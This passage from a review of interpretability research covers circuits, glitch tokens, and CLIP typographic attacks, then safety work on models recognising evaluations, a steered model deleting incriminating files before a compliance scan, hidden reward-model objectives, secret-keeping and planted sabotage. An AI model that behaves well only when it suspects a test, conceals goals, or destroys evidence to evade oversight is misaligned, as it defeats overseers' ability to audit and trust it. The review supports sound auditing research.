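(50% + 200%) / 2 = 125%.

Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure for their circuit too. The average also did not show the large differences between prompts, and the circuit matched the model poorly on many of them.

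Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that reports what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its activations with those from another text doesn't, because the positions are the same for every text. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task. Similarly, researchers have to decide whether explaining why the model predicts "Mary" includes explaining how it knows that a name should come next.

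### Sorting examples before looking for a circuit

Automated methods usually score every connection on every example and then average the scores. If half the examples depend on connections 1 and 2 and the other half on connections 3 and 4, all four get a moderate score and may end up in one circuit.

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains just one mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this in Llama 3.1 8B by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and reading a list of objects in boxes to say what a given box contains. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as each task's own circuit.

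They then wrote 32 versions of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Across three models, the 136 comparisons came out as follows:

| Did the circuits transfer? | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. If each circuit has 100 connections, an overlap of 0.45 means that they share about 62, and 0.55 means about 71. Even the circuits that failed in both directions therefore shared most of their connections. Any drop larger than sampling noise counted as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others were severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about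 the eighth.

Their proposed solution is to group the examples first:

1. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the correct answer on each example.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total.
3. Compress the resulting pattern to 20 numbers and group examples with similar patterns, using a standard clustering method.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

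The method doesn't require labels for the task or version each example came from. For GPT-2 small, it divided a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences into seven groups, each containing only one task. It also largely separated the versions in the seven pairs whose circuits had not transferred. At least 87% of those examples were in groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random grouping.

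### What the groups do not establish

When Rai and colleagues sorted versions of a single task, they set the number of groups themselves because the method's automatic choice produced too many. The circuits from the groups were also less distinct than the groups themselves. Different circuits clearly worked on different versions in only four of the seven pairs, and random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. Transfer in only one direction is also ambiguous, because one version may use everything the other does and more.

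Differences between circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for two sets of connections that could each do the indirect-object task but overlapped as little as possible. Each set scored 100% with everything else set to zero, and their overlap was 4.1%. Both circuits came from the same examples, so different examples can't explain the difference. The result does not show that the model normally uses two separate routes, because the search was designed to find alternatives. Removing one set from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, although most of the other set was still there.

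The circuit found for a task also depends on the method used to find it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two automated methods on six tasks. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. With that method, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit.

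### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) began with a circuit for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B that had a faithfulness of 96%. In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", and later feed-forward layers produce the answer. Finding this circuit didn't show how those layers calculate the answer.

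The researchers therefore examined single neurons and found that about 200 per layer were enough. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of those numbers. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third does the same for numbers from 140 to 160. Together, the three give the correct answer, 158, the highest score, though none of them computes the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

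Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on sums that fitted the rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other sums. Wrong answers involved slightly more relevant neurons than correct ones, but those neurons gave the correct number less total support, so the mistakes did not come from having too few of them.

The rules may be only part of the mechanism. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied, represents numbers as points on a helix and combines them much as small networks do in modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that such periodic features are only part of the process. They also caution that people chose the types of rule, and that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

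### Whether behavioural tests would have been enough

Researchers could have avoided some of these problems without looking inside a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found the difficulty with repeated names by trying enough prompts. Testing more wordings would also have shown that GPT-2 small performs poorly with three people or an extra clause, so one set of templates could not represent the whole ability. Researchers also cannot use internal measurements to decide whether predicting that a name comes next is part of the task.

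Accuracy would not have revealed the other divisions. GPT-2 small does almost equally well with either order of names, and Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 96.2% of questions about the first box and 99.2% of those about the seventh. Harder prompts might have given a clue, since Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small handles two repeated names better when the answer comes first. But researchers needed internal evidence to show that the same head receives different information in the two cases. Rai and colleagues' circuits would have been hard to compare if the researchers had not first written versions that differed in one respect at a time.

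In arithmetic, the internal evidence was more informative than the behaviour. "Addition" correctly describes what the models do, and a list of their errors would probably not have led anyone to a neuron for results between 150 and 180. It was a mistake to expect one mechanism because the task had one name. Owls and gerbils solve the same problem with different circuits, and a single network may contain several partial solutions.

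*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) starts from the task instead of the neurons. The researchers defined the correct rule and possible rules of thumb before examining the models. They tested how well each rule predicted the models' answers and the effects of changing the models' activations. They favour the rules of thumb as the explanation but do not rule out that the same model also calculates exactly.

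## Behaviours first noticed by looking inside models

In most of the cases so far, someone knew about a behaviour before anyone looked for its mechanism. The best support for the mechanism-first view comes from a few discoveries made in the opposite order. Researchers examining a model's internals saw something odd, which led them to a behaviour they had not been looking for.

### Strings that models could not repeat

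Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) were developing a prompt-generation method that relied on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To check this, they clustered the 50,257 tokens used by GPT-2 and GPT-3 and looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre. They expected to find typical members of the clusters, but the same few strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

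They found little explanation in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the strings, wording the request 12 different ways. The model often said it couldn't hear, spelled out a different word or insulted the user. For example, it once replied "You're a jerk" when asked to repeat "StreamerBot".

In a follow-up, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, measured the problem in three models whose embeddings were public. They showed each model three examples of a string being copied, then gave it a new string to copy:

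| Model | 85 odd tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models copied nonsense strings well, so strange spelling was not the cause. The likely explanation is that developers choose a model's tokens using one collection of text and train the model on another. A username common in the first collection can get its own token but rarely appear in the second. The model then never learns how to use that token, and the token's embedding stays close to its random starting value.

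Rumbelow and Watkins also searched for more of these tokens without using the embeddings. They asked GPT-3 to repeat every token, gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT, and found 374 that caused problems. They classed 133 of these as truly weird. Most of the others were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed as "sovereignty".

Anyone with paid access to GPT-3 could have run this search, but few would have thought of it, because users rarely type such strings. At least one person had noticed the problem without looking inside the model. In a Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a user suggested trying to make GPT-3 repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" and described using the different wrong answers to tell models apart. Rumbelow and Watkins got the idea and a list of strings to try from the embeddings, but the behaviour itself was easy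 to see.

### Predicting which tokens will fail

Their original clue was not reliable enough for a systematic search, because the odd tokens were unusually close to the centre of all the embeddings in GPT-2 small and GPT-J but unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found a better indicator by considering how training changes embeddings.

Many models use one table of embeddings to read tokens and another to score possible next tokens. A token's row in the first table changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from any weight decay. The row for a rare token therefore keeps its small starting values or shrinks towards zero. To find such tokens in these models, Land and Bartolo look for the rows with the smallest norm.

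Other models use the same table for both purposes. Every row then changes at every training step, because the model also has to learn to give wrong tokens low scores. Tokens that are never correct all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector *u*, and calculate for every other row *e*

distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|).

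If *u* is (1, 0), a token at (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 4/5 = 0.2, and a token at (3, 4) has a distance of 0.4. The first token is the stronger candidate because its direction is closer to that of the unused tokens.

A low value is only a sign that a token is under-trained, so Land and Bartolo tested the top 2% of candidates in each model with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token. They confirmed a candidate if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. They typically confirmed 5–50% of the candidates, but the rate varied a great deal, with 7% confirmed in GPT-2 XL and 83% in Qwen1.5 32B.

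For OLMo, Land and Bartolo also ran the behavioural test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 failures. The 2% of tokens ranked highest by the internal indicator, 993 in all, included 175 of these. Testing only those tokens, one in 50, would have found 92% of the failures found by the full search. The confirmation rate was about 18% among them and 0.03% among the rest. OLMo's training data are public, so they could also check that the indicator closely followed how often each token appeared in training.

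### Written labels in images

In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron in a patient that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One responded to Spider-Man in photographs and comics, and to a picture of the word "spider".

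The neurons reacted so strongly to writing that Goh and colleagues expected a false label to change how CLIP classified an object. They attached handwritten labels to everyday objects, and the classification often changed. In one example, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP identified an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod.

To measure the effect, they wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 photographs, covering about 7–8% of the pixels, and counted how often CLIP switched to the intended category:

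| Text added | Intended category | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | From neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | By trying category names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | From neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | From neurons | 36.4% |

Examining the neurons turned up text that a search through category names would have missed. For example, the neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to "cheap" and to dollar signs. But even without any knowledge of the neurons, trying short category names also turned up effective labels, including "pizza" and "rifle".

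This case is not purely mechanism-first. The article's list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that the model was learning to read and with proposing the attacks, but doesn't say how he noticed. Standard image tests would probably not have exposed the weakness, because their photographs rarely carry misleading labels, but someone could have found it in an afternoon by testing the model with handwritten ones.

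The weakness persisted in many later models. *SCAM* (2025) tested 99 CLIP-style models on 1,162 photographs of objects next to handwritten sticky notes. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the writing covered. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%.

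Models with the same design scored between 68% and 92% on the labelled photographs, depending on which images and captions they were trained on. Chat models that used a CLIP model to process images often inherited its weakness, though a larger language model could partly make up for it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, lost less than 3 points.

Mechanistic research has also produced a possible defence against typographic attacks. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) identifies a circuit of attention heads that carry information about written text. Suppressing these heads makes CLIP less sensitive to misleading text in images, without retraining.

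### How attribution graphs work

Researchers could find glitch tokens by looking at single embeddings, and could study CLIP's neurons one at a time. Many behaviours depend on several steps, and Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace those steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the replacement model on which the graphs depend. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the original model's feed-forward layers. It takes the input to a feed-forward layer and predicts the output of that layer and later ones, whereas a sparse autoencoder, which it resembles, reconstructs the activations it receives. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

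The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed, which lets them add up the influences on a feature. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 2 and the error terms contribute 1, the total is 6, and half of it comes from "Texas".

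The full graph has too many connections to read, so the researchers remove the weak ones, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by suppressing or activating a group of features in that model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before running these tests.

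Some of the agreement is automatic, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph's direct connections. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The graphs also leave out what determines where attention heads attend, which was an important step when the model had to give the opposite of "small".

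### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that fitted the meaning and the rhyme.

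Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point changed the last word. Activating a feature for "green" at the line break could make the line end in "green", but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The researchers then activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

The planned word also affected the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features contributed to the earlier word "like", which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model led up to "habit" differently. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote about a peaceful night, but with the "green" feature active it described a meadow.

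This is strong evidence that the model sometimes plans ahead. It is less clear how often, because the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. The transcoder may have missed some plans, or the model may have written the other poems without planning.

The discovery that the model plans its rhymes concerns a mechanism more than a new behaviour. People already knew that the model could write rhyming couplets, and a model that improvised well might write the same ones. A tester could look for signs of planning in the words before a rhyme, but would find it hard to rule out improvisation. The interventions could distinguish planning from improvisation because they changed the plan without changing the first line.

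### Adding numbers and explaining the method

When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, one group of features produced an estimate that the answer was near 92. Another group computed the last digit of the answer, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. This method resembles the overlapping rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

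The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Yet when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process that it cannot report.

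Ordinary testing would have had trouble exposing this mismatch, because the answer was right and the explanation was reasonable. Mistakes might not have helped much either. If the rough estimate were too low, the model might answer 85, but someone who used the school method and forgot to carry the 1 would also get 85.

The addition features also led the researchers to places where the model was adding without being asked to. To understand the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, they looked at other texts that activated it. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the end of a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published its first volume in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is

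1959 + 36 = 1995.

When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. The last digit should be 8, since 9 + 9 = 18.

This is probably the study's best example of an internal finding that suggests a behaviour worth testing. Someone evaluating a model's arithmetic would be unlikely to start with bibliographies. But once researchers had found the feature, anyone could test for the behaviour without looking inside the model, by giving it references with different volume numbers and checking the years.

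Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiments, because Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can use the method on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented it, with support for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes one such attempt. In a small artificial network with a known design, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a few short paths that give the same output. Graphs from these tools, like those from the original, may therefore predict an answer correctly but misrepresent how the network reached it.

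### Using features to suggest behaviours

All these discoveries depended on someone noticing an odd string or an unexpected feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) try to automate this step with a system in which one AI agent searches for features and another tries to explain them.

A user asks in ordinary language for certain features, such as those related to Spanish. One agent runs the model on relevant and unrelated prompts, groups the prompts by their activations, and selects features that are much more active in one group. A second agent proposes several explanations of a feature. For each explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then revises the explanation if the results don't fit.

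In one case, a standard method had described a feature as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology, but the agent found that it responded to informal French. The system ranked a revised explanation above the first one for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for 64% with the weaker GPT-4o mini.

Testing improves the labels, at least by the system's own measures, but these figures are not evidence that the system finds behaviours researchers would otherwise miss. The user still has to name a subject to search for, and the comparison was with an untested label for the same feature. A fairer test of the mechanism-first view would give another agent the same computing power but access only to the model's outputs, and compare the behaviours the two agents found. The complete test of OLMo's tokens comes close to this, but only because a model has a limited number of tokens,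 whereas nobody can try every possible conversation.

A feature can also suggest a behaviour that nobody goes on to confirm. CLIP had a neuron that responded to both "terrorism" and "Islam", and another that linked illegal immigration with Latin America. Goh and colleagues treated these neurons as warnings of possible bias rather than proof, since a model could also use a neuron for hateful content to match hateful images with captions that reject them. To find out whether the model is biased, a researcher has to measure how it classifies real images.

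Looking inside a model can miss a behaviour. While running their own photographs through CLIP, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it could often identify pictures taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that they looked for a San Francisco neuron but could not find one, and that they could not explain the ability as a combination of simpler concepts such as "California" and "city".

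### Predictions that fail

Researchers seldom publish predictions that fail, so it is hard to tell how often findings inside a model correctly predict its behaviour. Suppose a team finds 40 interesting features, tests the behaviour that each suggests, and writes about the five that work. Readers see only the successes, although just one prediction in eight was right. Behavioural research has the same problem, since few people publish the prompts that revealed nothing. But a large dictionary of features makes it especially easy to keep searching until something looks interesting.

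Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they acknowledge that their published examples are a biased sample. The estimate measures how often the method produced an explanation they liked, not how often its predictions came true.

Land and Bartolo's record is more useful because it lists how many tokens they tested and how many they confirmed for each model. GPT-NeoX 20B's developers used the same text to choose its tokens and to train it, and 983 of the 993 candidate tokens were false alarms.

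## Tests that models recognise and goals that answers hide

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and a model with a hidden goal may deny having one. Both problems seem to call for evidence from inside the model.

### A perfect score

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests of the model, describes 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that give a model the chance to do something unethical and apparently get away with it. In one, the model has been passing a company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

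Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing misaligned in any of the 100 scenarios, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But the new model also wrote in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, so the first clue that it might have recognised the tests came from its behaviour.

Outside testers noticed the same thing. In scenarios devised by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of the model mentioned tests 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked models directly to tell tests from real use, the new model did about as well as earlier ones. It may have become more willing to voice suspicions, but no better at spotting tests. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that the model was sometimes more honest when its reasoning showed it had recognised a test.

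Anthropic also looked for suspicions that the model did not voice. One method needed only the scores that two models give to each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 gives the word "test" a score of 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3. With α = 1, the amplified score is 5. Choosing words by these amplified scores produced more mentions of tests, including in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. In that scenario, the model's output probabilities evidently reflected some suspicion that its answer didn't show.

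### Subtracting the suspicion

To find out whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers needed to change the suspicion. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model with an earlier version from its own training, and found features that had become more active on tests of misalignment. They labelled one of these "fake or suspicious content". In all they chose ten features that might help the model recognise a test, and made four more directions by subtraction. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

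They then steered the model away from each direction in turn while it worked through the honeypots, and did the same with ten random features as a control.

| Condition | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Steered away from one test-related direction | Mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% |
| Steered away from one random feature | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | About 11% |

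Subtracting any of the test-related directions made the model mention tests less often. In the scenario with the students, the model normally refused to delete the files. When the researchers subtracted a direction for being in a test, it finished its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model had not mentioned a test when it normally refused, so an unstated suspicion that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

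### Hidden behaviour or a disturbed model

The random features are evidence against the simplest objection, that any push of this size would make the model misbehave, but they do not fully rule it out. The researchers matched the random features in strength to the ten chosen features, but not to the four directions made by subtraction, whose lengths varied. They also set the strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that did not garble the output.

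The deletion of the files may be a side effect of steering. The model deleted them without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action or impaired its reasoning. A direction might also combine recognition of a test with concern for ethics, so that subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the pairs of sentences did not mention good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out.

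The figure of 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions, not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. With only 100 scenarios, a result of 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15%.

Other experiments suggest that recognising tests explained only part of the good behaviour. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned a test. Steering raised its misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the scenarios. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero whatever the researchers subtracted. Steering affected an earlier version of the model more than the final one, so later training had probably improved its conduct in other ways too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, drew a similar conclusion from the behavioural results, because the model had also improved in situations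 it could not have distinguished from real use.

When the researchers examined an earlier version of the model without steering it, the activity of four test-related features only weakly predicted whether it would misbehave. The features therefore seem to play only a small part in its normal behaviour.

Steering showed that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the tests, which is why the Google DeepMind team used it as an example of practical interpretability. But steering did not show that the model was deliberately hiding bad intentions, because, as Anthropic points out, thinking about a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles.

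*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes parallel work on models deliberately trained to act differently in tests. Researchers know how such a model acts outside tests, so they can check more cleanly whether steering restores that behaviour or produces something new.

### Later system cards

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same period, also recognised Anthropic's most extreme scenarios as tests. Simon Willison quotes a passage from the model's system card in which Anthropic declines to publish the full results because it doubts that they represent real behaviour.

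Anthropic removed scenarios that resembled honeypots from Claude Opus 4.5's training, but by the end of training the model still mentioned tests about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model against recognising tests raised misbehaviour only slightly. In conversations with an automated tester, steering with random features had a similar but weaker effect, so at least some of the change came from the disturbance that steering causes. The researchers could not compare the two models exactly because they had changed both the steering directions and the tests.

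In April 2026, Anthropic reported how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions. They found signs of recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns with an automated tester, most of which didn't mention a test, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In one conversation, a simulated bank customer hinted at suicide. The model's written reasoning treated the customer as someone who might be in distress, but the tool's descriptions referred to an AI safety test.

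In about 2,700 turns from real work inside the company, the tool found signs of recognition in only seven, or 0.3%. This suggests that it doesn't simply label everything a test. However, the tests were far more dramatic than ordinary programming, and a probe for the same property agreed only weakly with the tool.

Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or self-preservation. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of these results, the steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. In Claude Opus 4.7, steering had a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception.

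Claude Sonnet 5, whose system card appeared in June 2026, mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. Its activations also largely distinguished tests from real use, but Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour. The company still considers the trend worth watching closely. In its steering experiments, Anthropic has so far not found a model that behaves well only because it notices tests.

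### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers can test their methods for finding hidden goals by training a model to have one and asking other people to look for it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to write whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

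*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. The game therefore shows that greater access helped, but not how much the model's internals contributed, since the training data alone could have revealed the objective.

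People cannot play the same game twice, so another Anthropic team replaced them with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search of training data were both key to success. In one run, the agent examined the model's internals and suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models.

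### Secrets and planted behaviours

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box methods, which also use its internals. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret:

- a particular word, such as "gold", about which the model gives hints
- an encoded instruction in the prompt, which the model follows but won't reveal
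- the user's gender, which affects the model's advice although it denies knowing it

A smaller language model then had to guess the secret with the help of one method at a time. The most effective methods were black-box. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, because its training in secrecy might apply only to its own replies. With such methods, the guesser was right more than 90% of the time about the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

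White-box methods, including sparse autoencoders, also helped with these two secrets, but less. To check that the help came from the secret, Cywiński and colleagues applied some of these methods to the original model, where they gave little or no benefit. They suggest that the results were weaker because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves these methods nothing to find. No method worked well for the secret word when the guesser had only the model's replies to direct questions.

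AuditBench is a larger comparison, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about laws on AI. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The overall results included these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
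|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a prepared answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box, but without the helper model they were no better than ordinary chat. Much of their advantage came from trying many varied prompts. The agent often didn't vary its prompts on its own, and it never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. White-box tools might also benefit from more help of this kind, although Sheshadri and colleagues had already put considerable work into filtering the tools' output.

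Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's performance because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the autoencoders revealed features related to regulation, which the agent then asked about. This raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the features pointed towards competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating.

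### How planting affects the results

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know the right answer in advance, but how they plant it can determine which tool performs best. For an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model on little besides the secret. This affected the models' activations generally, and white-box methods looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the white-box methods lost their advantage.

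Black-box tools can benefit in a similar way. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training models on documents that described them, and others by training on example conversations. Having the model continue plain text, with the aid of a helper model, succeeded in over 80% of runs on the document-trained models, perhaps because they reproduced something like their training texts. On models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

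The comparisons can therefore show that a method finds certain planted secrets and that good prompting is a serious alternative to examining a model's internals, but not which method would find a goal that arose unnoticed in ordinary training. Such a goal might affect a model's activations more diffusely than narrow fine-tuning does, making it harder for white-box tools to find. A model might also conceal it better than these models concealed their secrets. Even on planted behaviours, black-box methods do not always perform better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

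A planted behaviour is much easier to find when the model doesn't try to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher identified all five within two hours from about 2,100 automated test conversations per model, without examining activations. The automated report and average scores revealed only one saboteur. To find the other two, the researcher had to read the most suspicious conversations, because the clearest evidence didn't show up in the averages.

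Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary model responses instead of planting them. One example was a coding mistake caused by misleading names in the prompt. They edited the prompts to see what changed each behaviour, and an AI agent had to predict the effect of each edit. Agents that could also use one of three tools for reading activations did no better than an agent that only read the conversation. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never whether that part caused the behaviour.

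These behaviours were simpler than a hidden goal, and nobody had trained the models to conceal them. The result still matters for system cards, where Anthropic uses similar tools to support claims about what a model believed when it acted. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such readings as only suggestive evidence about causes and, where possible, checking them by changing the prompt or the activations. The descriptions of Mythos Preview's unvoiced suspicions need this kind of check. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an attempt at such a check, but changing its activations may have altered more than its belief that it was in a test.
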